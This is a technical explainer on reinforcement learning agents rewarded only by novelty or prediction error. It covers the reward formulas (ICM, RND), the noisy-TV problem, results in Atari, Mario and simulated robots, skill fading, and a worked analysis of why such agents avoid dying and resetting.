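# Observed behaviour of agents driven only by novelty and prediction error

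## How an agent rewarded only for surprise is built

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and collecting reward. The reward usually comes from a task, such as the points in a video game or the distance between a robot's arm and the object it should reach. This is called extrinsic reward. An agent can also generate its own reward, called intrinsic reward, from how new an observation is or how badly it predicted that observation. Most researchers add intrinsic reward to a task reward to keep the agent exploring where task reward is rare. A smaller body of experiments drops the task reward and uses curiosity-only agents, which learn only from their own novelty or prediction error.

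Agents rewarded only for surprise are given no goal in the ordinary sense, but their behaviour has a pattern. They learn to play games they get no points for, avoid going back to the start, and under some conditions settle beside a source of noise. Most of this follows from how the reward is calculated.

The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed it at the Technical University of Munich in 1990 and presented it at a conference in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). In his design, a controller chose actions and a world model predicted the inputs that would follow. The controller earned reward whenever the model predicted wrongly. As the model improved on a familiar part of the world, the reward there dwindled, and the controller would get "bored" (his word) and turn to whatever the model could not yet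 predict.

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out a flaw in rewarding prediction error. Where the world is partly random, the model never stops making mistakes, so the controller keeps collecting reward for events from which the model can learn nothing more. He proposed rewarding the change in the model's reliability instead, an approach now called learning progress. He tested it in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed, and the model's error on the fixed part fell up to ten times faster than under random search. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) dated the two principles to 1990 (reward errors) and 1991 (reward improvements).

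Most of the experiments people cite today use the 1990 principle despite its flaw, mainly because rewarding learning progress instead would take too much computation. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) set learning progress aside because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it.

### The training loop

A present-day curiosity-only agent has two main parts. The policy is a neural network that takes in an observation and puts out a probability for each available action. The forward model is a second network that takes in the observation and the chosen action and predicts what the agent will observe next. Training repeats one cycle:

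1. The agent observes. In a video game the observation, $x_t$, is typically the last four frames of the screen, shrunk and turned to grey.
2. It acts, by drawing an action $a_t$ from the policy's probabilities.
3. The forward model predicts the next observation, or some summary of it.
4. The environment moves on, the real next observation $x_{t+1}$ arrives, and the program measures how far the prediction missed.
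5. That error becomes the reward $r_t$ for the step.
6. After a stretch of such steps the learning algorithm updates the policy, so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.
7. The forward model trains on the same stretch of experience, so that its predictions there miss by less the next time.

The last two steps work against each other, because one makes the agent better at finding large errors and the other makes those errors smaller. Schmidhuber's later *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019) describes the controller as maximising the errors that the model minimises.

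The learning algorithm pushes the policy towards the largest total error over future steps, not just the largest error on the next step. An agent can therefore cross ground that it predicts perfectly, receiving no reward on the way, to reach something unfamiliar on the other side.

### Two formulas for the reward

The forward-model reward starts from a quantity that information theory calls surprisal. Suppose the forward model gives a probability to every possible next observation. The surprisal of what actually happened is

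$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t),$$

where $\phi$ stands for a summary of the observation, its features. An outcome the model thought near certain scores about 0, one it gave a chance of one in two scores 0.7, and one in a thousand scores 6.9.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, made this simpler. They let the forward model $f$ put out a single best guess and treated the probability as a bell curve of fixed width around it. The logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance plus a constant, so apart from scaling the surprisal becomes

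$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2 .$$

Most of the experiments use this prediction error as the reward. Because the simplification fixes the width, the model cannot represent its uncertainty, and its predictions can only be nearer to or farther from what happens.

The other formula belongs to random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a couple of months later. RND is a novelty bonus, a reward that is higher for states the agent has seldom met. In a tiny world a program can simply count visits and pay, for instance, $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state. In a video game almost no screen occurs twice, so counting breaks down. RND gets round this with a network $g$ whose weights are random and never change, and a predictor network $\hat g$ that trains to copy $g$'s output on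 the screens the agent has seen:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat g(x_{t+1}) - g(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2 .$$

The output of $g$ means nothing in itself, but it is useful because $\hat g$ copies it well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on others. The RND team tested this on handwritten digits, training the predictor on zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that other digit the predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new ones. The formula contains no action and no earlier observation, so RND measures how unfamiliar the present screen is, without predicting what will happen next.

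Neither reward compares raw pixels. Pathak and colleagues explained why with the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will ever predict the position of each leaf, so an agent with a pixel-based reward would keep being rewarded for watching the tree, though the leaves have no bearing on anything it can do. The team sorted the causes of change on the screen into things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things that it neither controls nor is affected by. A good summary $\phi$ keeps the first two and leaves out the third. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learns such a summary through a side task, predicting which action linked two successive observations. The leaves don't help with that prediction, so the task does not train the network to encode them. A screen also has thousands of pixels, and small irrelevant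 details can dominate the total error.

Besides the ICM summary, the large-scale study tried the output of a random, untrained network and the compressed code of a variational autoencoder, which learns to squeeze an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. Random features never change, which makes them an easy target for the forward model, but they may miss something important. The ICM summary, which is learned by guessing actions, may leave out parts of the world that the agent cannot affect straight away. The autoencoder's code keeps nearly everything, possibly including noise.

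### Episodes, resets and the discount factor

An episode is one run of the environment, such as one game from the opening screen to game over. When an episode ends, the environment resets to a starting state. Reinforcement learning software has traditionally marked the end of an episode with a flag called "done", which can also affect what the agent learns.

The agent multiplies each future reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, once for every step until the reward arrives. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and with $\gamma = 0.999$, about 90%. The RND team tried both values in their curiosity-only runs. Schmidhuber's 1991 system already had a discount factor, because without one the sum of future rewards could be infinite.

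The learner cannot wait for the whole future to arrive, so it keeps a running estimate $V(x)$ of the discounted reward to come from each state. After every step it corrects that estimate towards a target. Gymnasium's *Gym Migration Guide*, the documentation of a standard software library for such environments, gives the traditional form, which in the present notation is

$$\text{target} = r_t + (1 - \text{done}) \cdot \gamma \cdot V(x_{t+1}).$$

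When the flag is 1, the second term is zero, so the learner counts no reward after the episode ends and gives death a value of zero.

Whether the learner should drop its estimate of future reward at the end of an episode depends on why the episode ended. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a common mistake in which experimenters stop a run after a fixed number of steps for convenience, and the learner treats the cut-off as a real ending. Gymnasium has since split the old end-of-episode flag in two, one for a real ending and one for a run stopped by a time limit, and only a real ending removes the estimate of future reward.

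In their curiosity-only runs, Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal even for real endings. Death then becomes an ordinary transition to the opening screen of a new game, and the agent's return includes any prediction error it can still expect from there. They did this because the signal can leak information about the task to an agent that is supposed to have none, and because it strongly affects how these agents treat dying.

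### Why the reward keeps moving

A game's scoring rules are fixed, but a curiosity reward changes because the forward model trains alongside the policy. A corridor that gives a high reward on the first visit gives little on the thousandth. If the features are also learned, as in ICM, they shift during training, which also changes the prediction error. Only the change from the forward model is essential to the method. Random features remove the change from feature learning, which is part of the case for them.

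The reward therefore shrinks as the policy pursues it. One countermeasure is to divide the reward by a running estimate of how much the discounted returns vary, which keeps its scale steady as the raw errors fall. Another is to collect experience from many copies of the game at once, so that the policy can react before a temporary reward disappears. When the RND experiments went from 32 copies to 128, the predictor was trained on only a quarter of the experience, since it would otherwise have learned faster too and the rewards would have vanished sooner.

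### What a large error can mean

It is tempting to read a large prediction error as "this is new". The RND paper lists four separate causes of error, and only one of them fits that reading:

- Too little data. The model has seen few similar examples.
- Randomness. The thing to predict is itself a matter of chance, so no amount of data settles it.
- A model that cannot fit. The observation lacks some necessary information, or the network is too limited for the pattern.
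- Failed optimisation. A good predictor exists within the network's reach, but training does not find it.

Prediction error caused by too little data reflects novelty, and it is the only kind that fades simply because the agent has already been somewhere. The other three causes of error can keep producing reward indefinitely.

A little algebra shows how they mix. Write $\bar\phi$ for the average of the features that can follow a given observation and action. The expected reward is then

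$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \phi \rVert^2 = \lVert f - \bar\phi \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\phi).$$

The first term measures how far the model is from the best possible guess. Missing data, a poor fit and bad optimisation all contribute to it, and the part due to missing data is the reducible uncertainty. The variance is irreducible and remains even when the model is perfect. If the result of a fair coin toss appears in the features as 0 or 1, the best guess is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. A corridor that the model predicts perfectly gives no reward, so the coin remains more rewarding however many times the agent has tossed it. This is the simplest form of the "noisy TV" problem.

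The agent receives only the total prediction error, not the amount due to each cause. Random network distillation (RND) avoids two of the causes by design. Its target is a fixed function of the screen, so the target isn't random, and the experimenters can give the predictor a network able to represent that function. The predictor's optimisation can still fail.

### The 2018 study of 54 environments

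Much of the evidence on curiosity-only agents comes from "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning", by researchers at OpenAI, Berkeley and Edinburgh. Its 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated-robot tasks (a four-legged "ant" and a juggling paddle) and two 3D mazes.

The set-up was nearly the same in every experiment. Agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy. The team chose it because it needs little tuning. Agents saw only the screen, in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels. Typically, 128 copies of an environment ran in parallel for 128 steps each between updates, giving 16,384 steps per round. The mazes and robot tasks used 32 copies, and one large Mario experiment used 2,048. Before training, an agent acting at random took 10,000 steps in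 each environment to set the scale of the observations.

In the curiosity-only runs, the agents received no score and no end-of-episode signal. The researchers recorded the score for their own evaluation, but warned that it is a rough measure because a game's points do not necessarily reward what exploration leads to.

Some agents in the study had rewards besides curiosity, though the abstract can give the impression that none did. The agents in its maze results also got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In a side experiment on five Atari games with rare rewards, the agents had both the score and the end-of-episode signal. Most results in the RND paper, including the famous ones on the game Montezuma's Revenge, come from agents that were also rewarded with points. The paper has one set of curiosity-only runs on that game.

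Unless the large-scale study states otherwise, each of its curves averages three runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Averages over so few runs can be unreliable. The RND team trained agents that did receive the score on Montezuma's Revenge, and their average over five seeds differed widely from a later one over ten, for what should have been the same setting. They attributed this mainly to discrete choices, such as leaving the first room by the left or the right, but said that changes in their code might have contributed. A difference of a few points between two curiosity-only agents, with three seeds each, deserves little weight, but a behaviour that appears across dozens of games is stronger evidence.

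## Attraction to dynamics that are hard to model

Burda and colleagues point out that prediction error is high where the agent has spent little time and where the dynamics are complex. More experience reduces the error in both cases, but much more slowly when the dynamics are complex. A model needs few examples to learn what an empty corridor looks like one step further on, but many to learn where a cube lands after a push.

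Suppose, for example, that walking across an empty room and pushing a cube both start with a prediction error of 1. Practice halves the walking error every 1,000 steps but halves the pushing error only every 20,000. After 5,000 steps of each, a step of walking earns a reward of about 0.03 and a step of pushing about 0.84. The learning algorithm favours whatever earns more, so the agent ends up at the cube. After 100,000 steps of pushing, the reward for pushing also falls to about 0.03, and the policy will drift towards anything the model still gets wrong, such as lifting, even though the reward contains no term for cubes or lifting.

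Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, wrote this down as a series of reward functions. Let $f^{(j)}$ be the forward model after $j$ training updates. The reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is then

$$r^{(j)}(s,a,s') = \tanh\!\big(\eta\,(f^{(j)}(s,a)-s')^2\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale and the tanh function keeps the reward below 1. In their system the policy learns from a store of 50,000 short stretches of experience, which the model labels with rewards in batches of 64. The store therefore mixes rewards from roughly the last 780 versions of the model, and the policy always pursues a slightly outdated average of them.

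### Atari games without the score

In the 2018 study, Burda and colleagues tested curiosity-only agents on 48 Atari games. Agents with inverse-dynamics features (the ICM summary) scored higher than an agent pressing buttons at random in 75% of the games (about 36), and agents with random features did so in 70% (about 34). An appendix caption gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period, so the headline figures slightly overstate performance over training as a whole.

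Random play is easy to beat, and these percentages count a narrow win the same as a large one. In some games, though, the agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score. The team cites Breakout, where each brick the ball removes earns points and also makes the pattern of bricks harder to predict.

The choice of features mattered less than one might expect, as long as the agent used some. Agents that used raw pixels did badly in all nine games where the team compared the methods. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in 55% of the Atari games (about 26 of 48), which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few runs per game.

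Burda and colleagues report that some curiosity-only agents did worse than random play, for example in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In a few games the agent seemed to be minimising the score. They suggest that in such games the score has little to do with exploration, or that the agent explores badly. The first explanation fits the reward well, because an agent rewarded only for prediction error has no reason to favour scoring over conceding, as long as both change the screen in ways the model has not learned.

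In ordinary one-player Pong, rallies got longer over training while the score levelled off, and the team concluded that the agent was maximising bounces rather than points. Rallies also grew when curiosity controlled both paddles. Keeping a rally going helps a player who wants to win until it is time to finish the point, but nothing in a curiosity-only agent's reward corresponds to finishing it.

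### Mario, juggling and the ant

Super Mario Bros. suits this reward unusually well because each level runs in one direction and its unfamiliar part mostly lies ahead. The team ran the random-features agent with the usual 128 parallel copies of the game and again with 2,048. In the larger run, the agent discovered 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, but it used sixteen times as much play per round of training. The researchers compared the runs by number of updates and explicitly made no claim about efficiency. The experiment suggests that at 128 copies the agent was limited by the amount and stability of its training rather than by the reward.

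A second Mario experiment tested whether the agents had learned anything beyond a route. The researchers trained agents on Level 1-1, moved them to a new level with curiosity still the only reward, and compared them with agents starting from scratch. On Level 1-2, which looks similar, the earlier training helped with both kinds of features. On Level 1-3, where the colour scheme changes from day to night, it helped only the agents with inverse-dynamics features. Two pairs of levels are thin evidence, and the researchers themselves called for more tests, but the results suggest that at least some of the skill carried over between Mario levels.

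The robot tasks had no levels. For the juggling task, the team modified a simulated table game to have one paddle and two balls. The agent chose among 25 paddle movements. It learned to intercept and strike balls that came into its area, and the number of bounces, used as a stand-in for a score, rose over training. The agent was probably drawn to striking the balls because a ball in free flight soon becomes predictable, while a ball that has just hit a moving paddle stays hard to predict for longer.

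The ant, which has eight joints and stands on a track, developed a walking-like movement, but the evidence here is much weaker. The simulator measures progress along the track, and an ant driven only by curiosity may walk in any direction, so the team had no good number to report and referred readers to a video. Burda and colleagues released recordings of their agents in all 54 environments, so others can check the description, though a recording doesn't show how often the behaviour appears across runs.

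### The game designers' curriculum

Burda and colleagues credit game designers for the many points collected by agents that are not rewarded for points. Game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at guiding people through a space. They introduce new material as the player masters the old, and the points tend to follow the same path. An agent that moves on whenever its model has learned the current part of the game will therefore happen to follow the designer's curriculum.

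This explanation is plausible, and probably true of Mario, but the study never tests it, for instance by scrambling the order in which a game introduces its difficulties. Atlantis and Ice Hockey had designers too, and there the alignment failed. The study also needs to rule out that agents look competent in some games just because they stay alive, whether or not they are following a curriculum. Burda and colleagues noticed that in Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. The curriculum explanation also doesn't account for the ant, which walked on an empty track, or the two balls, which had no curriculum.

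So it is worth looking at worlds where nobody laid out a sequence of challenges, and asking whether a sequence of behaviours appears anyway.

### One object, then two

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, built such a world at Stanford. Their agent is a sphere with a camera in a 10-by-10-metre room. It can roll forwards and backwards, turn, and push or twist any object that is in view and within 2 metres. The room holds one or two objects from a set of 16 simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids. The agent receives no task reward.

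In the main version of the learning system, one network guesses the action from the images around it, which is only a side task in ICM, rather than predicting the next image like the usual curiosity-only agent. The agent seeks situations where that guess is wrong. A second network, the "self-model", learns to predict how large the first network's errors will be over the next $T$ steps, given the present view and a proposed action. The agent adds up those predicted errors and usually picks an action with a high total. Another version predicts the next observation in a compressed form, much as ICM does.

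At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the model's error fell as it learned how the agent's own movements change the view. The error then rose because the agent had started spending its time with the object, where the model still made many mistakes. The model had not got worse, since its error stayed low on separate test data containing only self-motion. By the end, an object was in play in about 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that had the same kind of learning model but acted at random.

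A control makes it fairly clear that the object was in play mainly because the policy sought out prediction error, though good visual features also contributed. With the model's visual layers frozen at random values and the same error-seeking policy, the object was still in play in 48% of frames. The version that predicts the next observation reached only 13%.

With two objects in the room, a further stage appeared. After the agent had played with one object for a while, the error rose again, and the agent gathered both objects and acted on them together. Its average distance from the objects fell to about 2 metres, the limit of its reach. This result is the basis for the often-repeated claim that curious agents go on to prefer two objects to one, but it holds only under narrow conditions. The stage required the action-guessing version and a horizon of 40 steps, and it did not appear with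 $T=5$. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018), a shorter companion paper, reports that an agent with $T=20$ learned to play with one object but never with both. The version that predicts the next observation did not reach the stage even with a long horizon. The horizon probably matters because bringing one object to the other takes many steps that bring little reward by themselves.

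Some of that 61% may also reflect attraction to errors that no amount of play could remove. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object doesn't move however hard it presses, so the agent can't work out the force from the images and will keep guessing wrong. Haber and colleagues describe this flaw and list it among the problems they had not solved.

Attraction to hard-to-model dynamics can't fully explain the agent's behaviour, because its play did teach the model something. On test scenes with an object within reach, the curious agent's model identified the applied force 51% of the time, against 42% for the model that had learned from random behaviour. A simple classifier using the curious agent's visual features named the object's shape correctly in 28.5% of cases, against 12.3% with the other model's features. Training with two objects raised these shape accuracies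 to 39.7% and 16.1%. The main results also held when the team halved the size of the room and the agent's top speed.

### A robot arm and a humanoid over 100,000 episodes

Groth and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, followed two simulated robots for much longer. One was an arm with a three-fingered gripper, in front of a bin holding a red and a blue cube. The other was a small humanoid with 20 joints. Each trained for 100,000 episodes, rewarded only for prediction error. The arm's episodes lasted 20 simulated seconds each, so it trained for about 23 days of simulated time.

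The table gives the order in which the team saw behaviours appear. Episode counts are approximate.

| Episodes | Arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pushes both cubes, with no favourite | Learns to stay upright |
| 15,000 | Has begun pushing cubes up the sloping walls of the bin to pick them up; settles on the red cube and lifts it | Stumbles forwards and backwards, hardly lifting its feet |
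| 25,000–30,000 | Lifts without help from the walls | Swings its arms and takes bigger steps |
| 40,000 | Carries cubes over long distances, lower down, and takes them out of the workspace | Balances on one foot; catches itself when falling backwards and goes on to sit down |
| 55,000 | – | Returns to walking, now with quick turns and backward leaps |
| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Repeats its balancing with knee-bends and stretches |
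| 80,000 | Starts moving both cubes at once | – |

Much of this fits the idea that the reward shrinks as the model learns. A cube on the floor of the bin can slide and turn, while one in the air can also change height and fall. Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting reinforced itself once discovered, because it added a new dimension in which the model could be wrong, and that this is why the arm stuck with the red cube. Once the model could predict lifting fairly well, the arm did other things with the cubes. It did not fall into extreme motions such as spinning, which other researchers had seen in agents of this type.

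The humanoid's return to balancing at 70,000 episodes is harder to explain, because the model had already trained on one-legged balance. The humanoid may have been rewarded for variations on that balance, or the model's predictions for those postures may have worsened while it trained on walking, making an old skill rewarding again. The paper does not establish the cause.

Each timeline comes from a single random seed and a single simulated robot. The accompanying curves average 20 test runs for each saved version of the policy, which measures how reliably that version behaves but not whether a second training run would go the same way. Groth and colleagues state that varied, recognisable behaviours emerged consistently, but the order and dates describe only one arm and one humanoid. Descriptions such as testing the stability of a cube are the researchers' interpretation of the video.

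Although nobody wrote a curriculum, the set-up also shaped the behaviour more than the word "emergent" suggests. Neither robot used a camera. The arm's model received 72 numbers describing the scene, and 48 of them described the two cubes, including their positions, orientations and speeds. Disturbing a cube therefore produced error in many numbers at once, and an arm that left the cubes alone missed most of the available reward. The bin's sloping walls also made lifting easier to discover. For the humanoid, the simulation stopped whenever the hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright, so the leaping and sitting had to stay within that limit.

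### Skills that fade

The arm did not reliably keep its skills as it learned new ones. It lifted most steadily between about 20,000 and 35,000 episodes, and then carrying took over. Groth and colleagues describe many behaviours as emerging and then being overwritten as the objective shifted.

The loss of skills has two causes that act together. The reward for a skill shrinks as the model learns to predict its results, so the incentive to repeat it weakens. Because one network holds the whole policy, training it on a new behaviour also alters the weights that produced the old one. Researchers call this second problem catastrophic forgetting, and it affects any neural network whose training data shift over time. A task reward would continue to reinforce the old skill and so keep it in training, but curiosity alone does not.

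In the random network distillation (RND) paper, Burda and colleagues ran curiosity-only agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of linked rooms in which players score points by finding keys and other objects. The agents' scores rose for a while, because an agent must pick up a key to open a door and see the rooms behind it. The agents scored best when they interacted with the objects, but once those interactions became repetitive they had no incentive to continue, and their returns did not stay high. In the best setting, with a discount factor of 0.999 and no end-of-episode signal, four of five runs reached a best return of 6,700 points, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

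The final policy of a curiosity-only agent is a poor guide to what the agent has been able to do during training. Its score can be lower at the end of training than in the middle, even when the learning algorithm works correctly. A paper that reports only the best return may therefore describe the same run very differently from one that reports only the final return.

Groth and colleagues tried saving copies of the arm's policy as a simple remedy. They stored a copy every 100 episodes and later used the copies to help a new policy learn to lift the red cube. The new policy started from random weights and received a task reward, so it was not a curiosity-only agent. It drew on five frozen copies through a training method that combines several policies. The team picked the five at random from a single period, either the first, second, or third 10,000 episodes.

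Policies saved in the second and third periods sped up the learning considerably, bringing it level with a tuned comparison method in which engineers had written extra rewards for reaching and moving the cube. This part of the study used five seeds per condition, so its results are more reliable than the timelines. The helpful policies came from the period when the arm had been learning to lift, which is good evidence that the behaviour in the videos was a usable skill. But the test stopped at 30,000 episodes, so it did not measure how much had been lost from 40,000 onwards, when the arm had moved on to carrying. It also did not show how a system could choose which of a thousand saved policies to keep before anyone has specified a task.

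### Newer work on simulated robots and games

Studies from 2026 broadly support this picture, with corrections. The first is that a robot can earn more reward from large movements without finding them harder to model. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, trained simulated robot arms on intrinsic reward only, and report that raw prediction error biases the policy towards large, forceful actions. Bigger movements change the observation more, which leaves more room for error. The bias is steep because the error is squared. If a model always misjudges a change by 10% of its size, doubling the size of the change quadruples the reward, although the relative error is the same.

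Their remedy compares each error with the error one should expect. A small extra network learns to estimate the usual prediction error $b_t$ for the present state and action, and the agent earns

$$\bar r_t = \max\big(0,\ \log(e_t+\epsilon)-\log(b_t+\epsilon)\big),$$

where $e_t$ is the actual error and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm well-behaved. An error twice the usual size earns about 0.69, whether the usual size is large or small. An error that is always large earns nothing.

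The team trained a vision network on the images each agent had gathered, then judged the agent by how well the network could rebuild 3,000 unseen images of the robot. Their baseline agent earned reward only for images that this network reconstructed badly. Relative to that agent, prediction error alone cut the reconstruction error by 3.7%, raw prediction error added to the baseline reward cut it by 6.8%, and the corrected version added the same way cut it by 14.5%. Random movement did 25.9% worse than the baseline. The corrected reward gave the best data, which fits the claim about forceful actions but does not directly demonstrate it. The result also suggests that some of the vigour in the older ant and humanoid videos may come from the size of the movements rather than their complexity.

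Roboticists disagree about whether curiosity leads robots to objects in a useful way. *PlayPolicy* (2026), which trains robot hands from human play, claims that curiosity signals do not bias robots towards the safe, object-centred contact that skilled handling needs. The paper offers this as background and does not test it. The Stanford room and DeepMind arm experiments suggest that curiosity does lead to object-centred contact, at least in simulation, but neither measured safety.

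A different question is whether the supply of surprise ever runs out. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, argue that for RND and ICM it does, and that their rewards tend to zero as the agent covers the available states. (For ICM this assumes a world without irreducible uncertainty.) Their own method trains a network to judge which future states tend to follow a given state and action, and rewards the agent where the actual future matches that judgement poorly. If the network were perfect, the average reward would be

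$$H[S_f \mid s,a] + \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(s_f)].$$

The first term is large when many different futures $S_f$ could follow, and the second is larger when those futures are states the agent has often visited. The agent is therefore drawn to states from which it could reach many familiar ones. In a simplified setting, the researchers show mathematically that this reward has no stable resting point that an agent could easily reach, so the set of states the agent visits should keep changing during training.

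This method rewards unpredictable futures rather than one-step prediction error, but the agents had no task reward, and their behaviour resembles the earlier results. A simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze learned to jump over the wall, which no agent trained with the other methods did. Over five seeds, the agents covered more of their environments than RND and ICM agents. In Craftax, a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft, they unlocked more achievements, such as making tools.

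Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) found the same method less effective in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, which compared 24 intrinsic rewards inside one learning system. Each agent explored on intrinsic reward alone while a world model learned from its experience. The team then tested how well that world model could train separate controllers for particular tasks. Rewards based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress did best as a family. Plain prediction error gave an average gain of 17.7% across nine settings, against 12.8% for ICM and 0.8% for the method of Mohamed and colleagues. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because an agent can reach many states without collecting the experience a world model most needs. The other study counted the states and achievements an agent reached, while this one measured how useful its experience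 was for later tasks.

The comparison by Keller and colleagues also bears on the idea that curiosity does well in games mainly because it follows the progression their designers built. On 25 body-control tasks, with simulated bodies and no levels, many of the agents' world models supported controllers as good as those of an agent trained on the task reward throughout. In Craftax, whose achievements build on one another in a designed progression, the best of them reached 51% of the task-trained level. If that explanation were right, the results should have been the opposite. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to Craftax, which has no physics for a model to exploit and requires long chains of planning. Their measure differs from the Atari scores of 2018, so the comparison does not refute the earlier explanation. It does suggest that rich physical dynamics, which were also present in the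 ant, the juggling balls and the cubes, may help a curiosity-only agent as much as a well-designed progression.

Never Give Up, the method that helped most in Craftax, is also relevant to fading. It multiplies RND's long-term novelty by a measure of how much a state differs from those the agent has visited recently. Agents that explored with this reward and then practised for 500,000 steps with the task reward scored 15.8, against 5.9 for agents that only practised. The researchers attributed the advantage to memory on two timescales.

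## Why resets are avoided

A player in an Atari game must stay alive to see anything new, unlike an arm that can make mistakes freely because its episodes always last 20 seconds. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues found that curiosity-only agents avoid dying, although nothing in the reward marks death as bad. They describe death as "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". They argue that dying sends the agent back to the opening of the game, which it has seen many times and predicts well, so its prediction error there is low.

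The opening becomes boring because every run passes through it, while only some runs get further. Suppose 10,000 runs cross the first room of a game and 100 of them reach the tenth. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ novelty bonus is then 0.01 in the first room and 0.1 in the tenth. A forward model's prediction error shows a similar gap, because the model has trained on far more examples of the first room.

Pathak and colleagues (2017) trained a Mario agent on curiosity alone. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies without any reward for doing so. They suggested that it learned this because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, where its curiosity soon saturates.

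In both cases the agents were seen to avoid resets, but the cause is inferred. The large-scale study reports scores and average episode lengths. It did not test whether making a game's opening more or less predictable changed the agents' behaviour. Still, the inference follows naturally from the reward, and a small calculation shows how large the effect could be.

### What a death costs

Take a discount factor of 0.99 and an agent at the frontier, the edge of what its model predicts well, where each step earns 0.5. If that continued for ever, the discounted total would be

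$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50.$$

Suppose instead that the agent dies and needs 100 steps to get back to the frontier, crossing familiar ground that pays 0.05 a step. Its total is then

$$0.05\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} + 0.99^{100}\cdot 50 \approx 3.2 + 18.3 = 21.5.$$

Dying reduces the agent's expected future reward by about 28.5, which is more than half, even though no reward in the sum is negative. The entire loss is the reward the agent would have earned at the frontier during the time it spends getting back.

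For a frontier that pays $r_f$, a restart that pays $r_s$ and a return journey of $N$ steps, the cost of dying is

$$(r_f - r_s)\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

The second factor grows with the length of the journey. In this example, the loss from dying rises from 4.3 at 10 steps beyond the start to 44.7 at 500 steps. An agent should therefore take more care the further it has got. Comparing how often agents die at different depths in a game could test this.

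The first factor matters more. When the frontier offers no more reward than the start, the agent loses nothing by dying. Pathak and colleagues may have seen this when they moved a Mario agent trained on Level 1 to Level 3. Without further training, it covered an average distance of 319 in the game's units. After 1.5 million more iterations with curiosity as the only reward, the distance fell to 98. In their explanation, the agent reached a point it couldn't pass and had already learned everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly degenerated. An agent in this position has no incentive to keep the skills that kept it alive.

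The first factor can also be negative. If each of the 100 steps after a restart gave a reward of 0.8, dying would have a value of about 69, and the agent would do better to die than to stay at a frontier with a value of 50. Whether the agent avoids resets therefore depends on the rewards that follow them.

The example simplifies by assuming that the frontier gives a reward of 0.5 forever, when the reward shrinks as the model learns. If the reward is nearly gone, the agent loses less by dying than the example suggests, unless there is another frontier beyond this one.

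### The end-of-episode signal

This assumes that the learner keeps counting reward after a death. If it receives the end-of-episode signal, it stops counting, so dying is worth 0 and the agent loses the full 50, however interesting the start is.

The end-of-episode signal creates a confound. When an agent is trained with it, any reward that is positive at every step teaches the agent to survive, even if the reward has nothing to do with curiosity. In Breakout, where longer games score more, a reward of 1 for every step alive is therefore enough for a high score. A reward that is negative at every step teaches the agent to end the episode as fast as it can.

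Subtracting 0.6 from every reward in the worked example shows how much depends on the signal:

| | Value of staying alive | Value of dying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, no signal | 50 | 21.5 | Stay alive |
| Original rewards, signal | 50 | 0 | Stay alive |
| All rewards 0.6 lower, no signal | −10 | −38.5 | Stay alive |
| All rewards 0.6 lower, signal | −10 | 0 | Die |

Without the end-of-episode signal, lowering every reward by the same amount lowers the value of every course of action equally, so dying still reduces value by 28.5. With the signal, the same change reverses the agent's choice, because the agent then responds to whether the reward is above or below zero, and not only to differences in reward between places.

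Prediction error is a squared distance, so it is never negative, even after scaling. A prediction-error agent trained with the end-of-episode signal therefore has an incentive to survive even in a world that is equally dull everywhere. If the frontier and the start both gave a reward of 0.05 per step, dying would reduce the agent's return by 5 with the signal and by nothing without it.

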